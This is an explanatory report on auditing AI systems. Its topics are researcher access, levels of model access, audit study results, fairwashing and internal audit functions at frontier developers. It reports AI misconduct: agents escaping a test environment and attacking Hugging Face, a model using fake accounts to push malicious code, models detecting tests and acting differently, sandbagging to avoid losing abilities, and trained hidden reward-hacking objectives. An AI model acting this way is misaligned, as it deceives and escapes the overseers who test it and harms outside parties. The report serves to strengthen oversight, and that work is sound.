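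In 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, by then renamed *Sandvig v. Barr*, that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. The judge dismissed the case because the researchers therefore no longer risked prosecution. However, ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that the decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the judge left open the possibility that a company could sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* welcomed this decision as making clear that breaking a site's terms does not by itself create liability under the Act.

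A company can also stop a study by cutting off the researchers' access. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter shortly before the 2020 election, as Flux (2021) reported. In August 2021 it disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021). Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, said this happened hours after the team told Facebook that it was studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. The team said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project's access also lost it.

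Facebook accused the project of scraping data in breach of its terms, and suggested that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had required the company to act. Samuel Levine, a senior official at the commission, replied in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021) that the claim about the agreement was inaccurate. He said the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped Facebook was not using privacy as a pretext.

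That summer AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog group, ended a study of how Instagram ranked pictures. Its volunteers had also installed a browser add-on. The group said that Facebook, Instagram's owner, had warned of "more formal engagement" unless it resolved an alleged breach of Instagram's terms, and it took this as a threat to sue. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had made no such threat and had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy. Facebook did not sue before the study ended, but a ruling on hacking law would not have saved the study, because the group could not risk a lawsuit.

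A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits or prosecution if they act in good faith and follow set rules, such as limiting the personal data they collect. But Facebook stopped the New York study by closing accounts, and legal protection would not have reopened them. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked AI developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend the accounts of people doing it. A voluntary promise is quicker to obtain than a law, but a company can withdraw it.

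The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by obliging the largest online platforms and search engines to supply non-public data to approved researchers who study systemic risks. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data safe. A platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Raji and colleagues complained in 2022 that the Act reserved outside access for academics. The final law partly addresses this by also letting researchers at non-profit bodies collect data that is already public on a platform. These rules cover platforms and search engines, and give nobody a general right to inspect the inside of a frontier model.

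### Levels of access

In early 2024, most outside evaluators of frontier models could do little more than send prompts and read the replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this was too little, and distinguished several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can add |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions and attacks by trial and error |
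| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Better-guided attacks |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Calculated attacks, retraining, study of how the model represents ideas |
| De facto white-box | The same tools, run on the developer's servers so that nobody can copy the weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
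| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Tracing a fault to a decision the developer made |

Part of their argument is that a refusal can have several causes. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a weapon, the model may be unable to explain it, it may be able to but trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. An outsider sees the same refusal each time. An auditor who can switch off the filter and retrain the model can tell these cases apart. The difference matters because a thief with a copy of the weights could also retrain the model, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo its safety training almost entirely.

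White-box access also allows stronger attacks, because testers can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards failure, whereas black-box testers have to search by trying prompts. Some of the calculated prompts look like gibberish, and a person would be unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can sometimes use this method indirectly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on openly available models and then trying them on the closed ones.

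Inside access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. White-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs depending on whether a user claims to be liberal or conservative. If it doesn't differ, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to match the user's politics.

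Cen and Alur are more cautious. They regard black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and ask when an auditor needs more, since deeper access carries more risk. Their position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access whenever the stakes call for closer scrutiny, but Cen and Alur want a reason for each extra step.

Access has improved since 2024, but unevenly. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that when developers gave auditors more access than an ordinary user has, they typically did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and that they had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some developers have since let evaluators work inside the company, but access can still be narrow even after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke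 into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate, but they could examine only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

### How much access is enough?

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) compares what an auditor gains from deeper access with what it gains from more data (queries or conversations to examine) and more computing power. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varied all three resources, and measured how well each network did on three tasks.

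In a fairness task, the network estimated the gap between two groups' average results using 4 to 100 queries. It audited 1,650 small classifiers, programs that make yes-or-no decisions, which the researchers had built for the purpose. With a reasonably large network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifiers' outputs, which the queries already reveal.

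Another task was to detect cheating, since a dishonest company could answer an auditor's query with the system's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Adding the numerical score behind each answer raised its average by 0.08. Access to the internal layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output, raised it by roughly another 0.11, and no amount of extra data could replace that access.

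The task closest to frontier auditing was to detect lies by four openly available language models. On the same scale, a network given 3,000 conversations but no access to the models' internal layers averaged 0.90. Given access to one layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. For most of the models, access to more layers added almost nothing to the score.

Those scores were for the kind of lie the network was trained on, where someone had instructed the model to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, the network did no better than guessing for two of the models. More access sometimes made detection worse, probably because the network had learned peculiarities of the training examples. An auditor with inside access could therefore be confidently wrong about a new form of deception.

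The first two tasks used tiny systems with five inputs each, and none of the three tested for a dangerous ability, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. The general finding can still help auditors decide what access to demand. A fairness auditor may do better to ask for more queries instead of weights, while an auditor who suspects deception should ask for at least some internal access. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model had been given a hidden objective. A team with access to the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

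### Proving presence and proving absence

One successful test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model writes an attack on a computer network and the evaluator confirms that it works, the model has that ability even if it failed thousands of earlier attempts. But no number of failures can prove that a model lacks the ability because, as Casper and colleagues put it, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

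If an auditor sends *n* random queries and sees no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand queries without a failure suggest a rate below about 3 in 10,000, and it would take about three million to get below one in a million. This limit applies only to queries like those in the sample, but an attacker does not choose prompts at random and may keep trying until one works.

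Bias auditors are in a better position, because a small enough average gap may be acceptable. Vohra and Ravikiran could therefore try to rule out penalties above a certain size, instead of only reporting that they had found none. They set that size before running their test, using a smaller, earlier study of charitable aid in which models ranked Asian applicants up to 0.067 places lower than white ones. In hiring, they could rule out any penalty above 0.052 places for Black applicants, but in lending and medicine their tests were too imprecise to rule out one of 0.067. They also checked their method by planting artificial gaps in some of the data, and it reliably recovered large gaps but not the smallest. A frontier evaluator can copy this check by planting a known weakness and seeing whether the test team finds it.

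Deeper access makes a negative result more convincing, but it does not prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If specialists have removed the filters, retrained the model and given it good tools, and it still cannot carry out an attack, that is much stronger evidence than a refusal. Someone may still invent a better method later, and researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large model works inside, so they cannot list all its abilities. The lesson from bias auditing therefore applies only partly to frontier models. Outside auditors can find problems in both fields, but only in bias audits can they often give meaningful evidence that there are none.

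### The price of letting auditors in

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving auditors inside access. A leaked hiring tool would mostly hurt its vendor, but leaked frontier weights could give criminals or a hostile state a powerful model with no safeguards, and nobody could reverse the leak. Black-box access also carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model.

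Casper and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection. Under technical protection, the weights stay on the developer's servers and auditors run their tests remotely. This is hard to design because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Under physical protection, auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal protection consists of confidentiality agreements, conflict-of-interest rules and penalties, as in financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues add that the most sensitive material could go to only a few members of an audit team.

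With these protections, Casper and colleagues argue, auditors need not be a greater risk than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. This is plausible, but they offer no figures on leaks, and every extra person with access is another target for spies. The risk justifies keeping weights on the developer's premises and limiting who sees them, but not refusing all internal access, because an auditor can learn a lot without taking anything away. In the lie-detection experiment, for example, most of the benefit came from a single layer.

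## Systems that change, or behave differently, when audited

A well-conducted audit can still mislead the people who rely on it. The company may update the system afterwards, so that the findings describe a version nobody uses any more. The system may also respond differently to the auditor than to everyone else. In bias auditing, this would happen only if the company arranged it, but a frontier model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour without anyone at the company intending it.

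### When an audit expires

Many companies now build hiring or lending tools on a language model that they rent from a provider such as OpenAI or Google. They request the model by name but do not control what the provider runs under that name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated one fairness audit of such a model over 13 months to check how long the results stayed accurate.

Facchini gave each model a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a man or a woman from one of six origin groups. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run tested a model on all 216 combinations, 25 times each. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September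 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in all.

Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run. Facchini does not call this unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic, but the preference was large enough to track over time. Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Its preference for these founders had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. Its 2025 preference for French names over white American ones, which had been 0.30, had vanished. The nine effects in the audit had changed as a group by more than chance would explain, though no single change passed the strictest statistical test. Another run five weeks later detected no further change.

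The other three models were gone, so Facchini tested their successors. DeepSeek's results show how an old audit can mislead even when the bias persists:

| Advantage of elite founders | DeepSeek's 2025 model | Its 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving any money | 7 percentage points higher | 33 percentage points higher |
| Average amount, among funded founders | €30,435 more | €9,403 more |

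An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a big improvement, while the gap in who received funding had grown almost fivefold.

Customers may get little warning of such changes. Providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice, though their policies stated six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed this in a changelog, but customers could not have learned it from the model's replies.

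The 2025 run did not record which model replied, so Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced it. Facchini also repeated each model's run only once, so ordinary variation could explain some of the smaller changes. But three of the four models disappeared, and that is reason enough to doubt a rule such as New York City's, which lets an audit result count as evidence for up to a year.

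Facchini wants providers to label every reply with the model version that produced it, and wants each change of model to trigger a new audit. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that each finding in a frontier audit list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding might hold only while a certain filter is switched on and the model has no internet access. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change from day to day.

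This should be easier to arrange for frontier models than for hiring tools in one respect. An employer doesn't know when its provider changes the model, but a frontier developer knows when it changes its own, and a law or contract could require it to tell the auditor. But the developer can change the risk without changing the model. Anthropic relaunched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter, and a developer can just as easily give a model new tools. Findings about abilities are also less durable than Facchini's finding about elite universities, which held for every successor. If auditors find that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, they can't assume the same of its successor, which will probably be more capable.

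An audit can also come too late. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Fairwashing

Researchers call it fairwashing when a company makes an unfair system look fair to an auditor. Biswas and colleagues mention three forms studied in earlier research: a company can give fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions, supply an unrepresentative sample of its decisions, or answer the auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones. The sample matters because the usual measures of fairness depend on which cases the auditor examines, as *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) explains.

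A few false answers can be enough to hide a bias. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 1,000 invented loan applications, 900 from men and 100 from women, and the lender's system would approve 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Ten false answers, 1 per cent of the total, would close the gap. If the auditor had sent 500 applications from each sex, closing it would take 50. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proves, in general, that the number of false answers needed rises with the amount of unfairness and with the size of the smallest group in the test. Auditors can therefore make cheating harder by testing equal numbers from each group.

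Auditors can also look for signs of cheating in the answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has collected cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a content filter should clearly allow. If the company gets too many of these wrong, the auditor suspects manipulation. This works only if the cases stay secret. The paper proves that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. Even with secret cases, the auditor has to tolerate some wrong answers, because honest systems make mistakes too, and a company can hide some unfairness within that tolerance.

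An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), also found that if a company can manipulate its answers and its model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries can measure unfairness better than random sampling. So methods that save queries by choosing them carefully may lose their advantage when the company is dishonest.

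An auditor who sees only the answers to test queries cannot compare them with what real users get. Access to the system's internals can help, as it did in the cheating experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

Nobody knows how common fairwashing is. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company gave them, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently during a study of political polarisation than it had before. Neither case proves that Meta meant to deceive anyone, but both show the risk of relying on a company's cooperation.

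### Why surprise helps

A company has to know which queries come from an auditor to answer them differently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to warn platforms before an audit, and that manipulation is easier when all the queries arrive together. Sock-puppet audits avoid both problems. If a company cannot tell the auditor's queries from ordinary users' queries, it can pass the test only by treating real users fairly as well.

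Evidence from healthcare supports surprise inspections but also shows their limits. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied unannounced accreditation visits at nearly 2,000 American hospitals. Among older patients admitted during the week of a visit, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but the patients were otherwise similar, so the most likely explanation is that staff worked more carefully while inspectors were watching. The hospitals could not prepare for a particular date, but they could still react once the inspectors arrived.

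American nursing homes also receive unannounced inspections, but these come about once a year, so managers can guess roughly when the next one is due. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) used daily payroll records and found that staffing rose around the time of an inspection and fell afterwards. An inspector who counted staff only during the visit would have overestimated the home's usual staffing.

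For a frontier developer, the equivalent would be auditors who arrive at irregular intervals, choose which internal model to test, and compare what they see with records from the previous weeks. This would make it harder for a company to prepare a model or a team for the visit, but it would not necessarily change how the model behaves.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which describes its tests on unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave, in 96 per cent of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, also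 gives this figure.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or may behave the same either way. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and another AI model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The judge found this in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

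Auditors can measure the effect with a paired test, like the one for names on CVs. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The study took a couple of days and used one task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The 34 per cent may also be too low, because the model could have suspected a test without being told.

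A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported. The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even if the model thought nothing was real.

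Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card (the developer's published account of a model's testing) quoted in *Igor Ivanov's shortform*. But the model often said it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

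Auditors cannot simply count how often a model says it is being tested, because it may recognise a test without saying so. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how researchers examined the internals of an early Mythos model and found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do worse than it can on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be especially serious in a safety audit, because developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by measuring what it can do.

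Apollo Research demonstrated the behaviour in 2024, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a reason to do well in an arithmetic test, it got 99 per cent of the answers right. When it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove its ability to do arithmetic, it got 34 per cent right, though nobody had told it to underperform. The situation was artificial, so the result shows that a model can do this, but not how often models do it in real audits.

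*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK institute, tested whether auditors could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the underperforming models. However, it also improved some of the honest models, so an auditor could not treat a sudden improvement as proof of sandbagging. This may not matter much for a safety audit, since the main aim is to find out what the model can do.

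*Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. That source may be getting less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires testing methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, as Apollo Research (2026) notes. The code also requires developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their risk assessments.

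### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the hidden-objective experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes how they trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, the automated scorer that developers use to train a chatbot. The language model would try to do whatever the scorer mistakenly rewarded, even when that did not help the user. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

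Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing what the objective was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and trying to provoke the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send queries to the model and did not find the objective.

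The result suggests that inside access helps, but one failed team is weak evidence. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which helped more. This matters because a developer might agree to share only one. The experiment is perhaps more useful as an example of how to test auditors with a planted fault.

### Which defences carry over

Surprise inspections also help in auditing a developer, because managers and staff can prepare for an inspection they expect. They help much less in testing the model, which gets no advance notice anyway and responds to its input during the test, much as the hospital staff reacted when inspectors arrived.

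Realistic tests should help with models, but a realistic test is harder to make than a realistic CV. A screening tool reads a page or two of text, while an AI agent may work for hours in a test environment and come across many details that seem artificial. Connecting the test to real systems would make it more convincing, but the July incident shows that this could lead to an attack on someone outside the test.

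Comparing behaviour during an audit with behaviour in ordinary use is the method that carries over best to AI models. Payroll records exposed the nursing homes because they covered the days when no inspector was there, and auditors could compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its real work. A large difference would be a warning even if nobody could explain it. Auditors would need the developer's help to get the logs, and would have to protect users' privacy. The logs would also contain few examples of the rarest and most dangerous behaviour, so they could supplement tests but not replace them.

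Bias auditing offers no precedent for a system whose behavior under test may mislead its own developer. A CV-screening tool behaves differently in an audit only if someone designs it to, so bias auditors have mainly had to worry about the vendor's honesty. A frontier developer could cooperate fully and still give auditors a false impression of its model. Fines and whistleblower protections may deter a company from cheating, but they don't change how a model responds to a test. To detect a model that behaves differently when tested, auditors need newer methods, such as examining its internal activity for signs that it has identified a possible test, or training it further to bring out abilities it has not shown. Both require inside access, and neither is reliable enough to use alone.

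The testing software may need checking too. According to IAPS, developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated those same models, which could give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage its own tests. An auditor who relies on a developer's testing software should find out which models helped build it, and repeat the most important tests with software the audited model did not work on.

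## Audits that companies make of themselves

Employees already have much of the access that outside auditors must negotiate for. They can test a model before release, look through its training data and ask the engineers about their choices. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes how a team of employees could use this access to audit a product while colleagues are still building it. Eight of the nine researchers who wrote the paper worked at Google.

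### The five stages of an internal audit

The framework borrows from industries with a longer history of audits. It takes failure modes and effects analysis from aerospace. A team using this method lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. The framework also takes the design history file from the medical device industry. This record lets an inspector reconstruct how a product was developed. Because the AI industry had no agreed standards, the auditors measure the product against the company's own published principles.

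| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building which part, and interview them | Map of the people involved, interview findings, first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and fill in missing ones | Checklist, model cards (a model's intended uses and performance), datasheets (where the data came from) |
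| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results, chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend a decision | Final risk analysis, repair plan, design history file, summary report |

Raji and colleagues work through the stages with an invented consultancy, Company X, and two invented clients. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth will fail more often for some people, such as autistic customers and people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face. The datasheet shows that 78 per cent of the people in the training photographs are 45 or younger, and tests confirm that the software works less well for under-represented groups. The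 auditors suggest retraining it on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer chooses it. With those changes, Company X can go ahead.

The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. The auditors test the tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. Here they may recommend that Company X delay or cancel the project. Since the case is invented, it can't show whether a real consultancy would turn away a paying client.

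Outside auditors usually start after release, when a system may already have hurt people. Internal auditors can trace a fault to a choice of dataset while the dataset is still easy to change. They can also make the product team write missing documentation. An internal finding can stop a product before launch, as when Amazon dropped its hiring algorithm after its own review.

However, the auditors in this framework only advise. Management decides whether to launch, and the framework doesn't specify who chooses which products to audit. A company could follow all five stages faithfully in every audit it runs and still never audit its riskiest product. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests.

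### When findings met commercial interests

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the framework, led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment at once, while Gebru says Google fired her. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

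The demand to withdraw the paper and the two departures are well documented, but the motive is disputed. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research, and critics said the company was protecting a technology important to its business. The paper surveyed risks and did not audit a Google product, but an internal auditor could conclude from what happened to its author that reporting unwelcome findings might put their job at risk.

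NBC News reported in July 2020 that researchers at Facebook had tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. They found that the rules were about 50 per cent more likely to disable the accounts of users who seemed to be Black than of users who seemed to be white. Employees alleged that managers told the researchers to stop the research and not to share it with colleagues. Facebook did not deny telling some researchers to stop, but said their method was flawed.

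A year later Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and US authorities. The documents show that the company's researchers had warned of harms, including that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen also claimed that executives knowingly put profit before safety, but this is an interpretation of the documents, and the company rejects it.

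Twitter's ethics team had more success at first. In 2021 it reported publicly that the company's photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using the software. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter eliminated the team in layoffs that cut about half its staff in a day. Layoffs that broad are poor evidence of retaliation, but they show how easily a new owner can end a voluntary audit programme.

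These cases became public because something went wrong. An internal audit that quietly fixed a product would rarely make the news, so the cases cannot show how often companies suppress findings. But in these companies, the person who dislikes a finding may also control the auditor's job, budget and right to publish.

### A proposal for frontier developers

Banks and listed companies partly solve this problem by having their internal audit departments report to the board of directors, and not only to the managers they audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a frontier developer could do the same. A chief audit executive would lead the department and draw up a plan of audits for the board to approve, so the executive and the board would choose what to audit.

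The 2020 framework starts from a product's intended use, but a frontier model has too many uses to list. Gomez and colleagues start from a risk instead. For example, auditors might trace the steps by which a criminal could use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, and identify the safeguards that should interrupt each step. These safeguards fall into three levels:

| Level | Example of a question for the auditors | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Cost |
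|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the company's tests bring out the model's full hacking ability? | Quickly | High |
| System | Would monitoring detect misuse, and could staff contain it? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low |

An audit of governance alone can miss technical problems, though a company might be tempted to stop there because such an audit is cheap and doesn't disrupt anyone's work. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but it had left known software flaws unrepaired.

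Gomez and colleagues compare staffing audits with employees, an outside firm or a mixture of the two. They favour a mixture in which the chief audit executive is an employee, outside specialists join for particular audits, and only employees handle the most sensitive material. Staff who helped design a safeguard would have to wait before auditing it.

Annual audits are standard in other industries and may be enough for governance. But major frontier models were coming out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between yearly audits. The paper therefore suggests auditing the fastest-changing risks more often, at least after a serious incident, and using automated checks for things such as access to unreleased models. An unexpected problem could also prompt a quick review of six to eight weeks.

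Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. Gomez and colleagues divide this information into four kinds: structural (who is responsible for what), procedural (how safeguards should work), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (model weights, logs and test results). Without operational information, auditors can confirm that a sensible policy exists but not that anyone follows it. Auditors would examine the weights in a sealed computing environment, for a limited time and under monitoring. Auditors without enough access would have to say that they can offer only limited assurance.

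Findings would go to management and the board, and a named person would be responsible for fixing each problem. In one illustrative finding, the company has deleted the records of a misuse incident under its normal retention rules before investigators could study them. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, perhaps for 90 days. All this comes from practice in other industries, and the paper offers no results from a frontier developer.

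### What developers do now

Frontier developers already produce much of the model-level paperwork. Their system cards report test results and known weaknesses, much like the model cards and test reports in the 2020 framework. Gomez and colleagues found that outside evaluations and security certificates supported particular technical claims, but saw little evidence that anyone was checking governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. METR, an outside organization, has since examined some of these areas through its work inside four companies in early 2026.

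Developers also have internal bodies that resemble parts of an audit department. At Anthropic, an internal stress-testing team reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR, an outside organization, reviewed it too. At OpenAI, under the 2025 version of its safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees advises management on whether safeguards are adequate, and a board committee oversees the process. The advisory group takes part in release decisions, so it is badly placed to audit its own recommendations. An internal auditor would check afterwards whether the decisions followed the rules.

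In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported a watchdog group's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. An audit department with a list of the company's promises could check before a launch whether the promised assessments had been published.

The other dispute concerns the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A system-level audit could have tested beforehand whether an escape would set off an alarm and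 whether anyone would respond.

### Who protects the auditors?

A developer could adopt the stages, checklists and files of bias auditing within months, but would find it harder to ensure that employees can record unwelcome findings without losing their jobs.

In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact during its review, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

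OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company told him in person that the reason was instead how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three deny mishandling sensitive information, and OpenAI has not disclosed what information it means. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) found no report of an outside review of either account.

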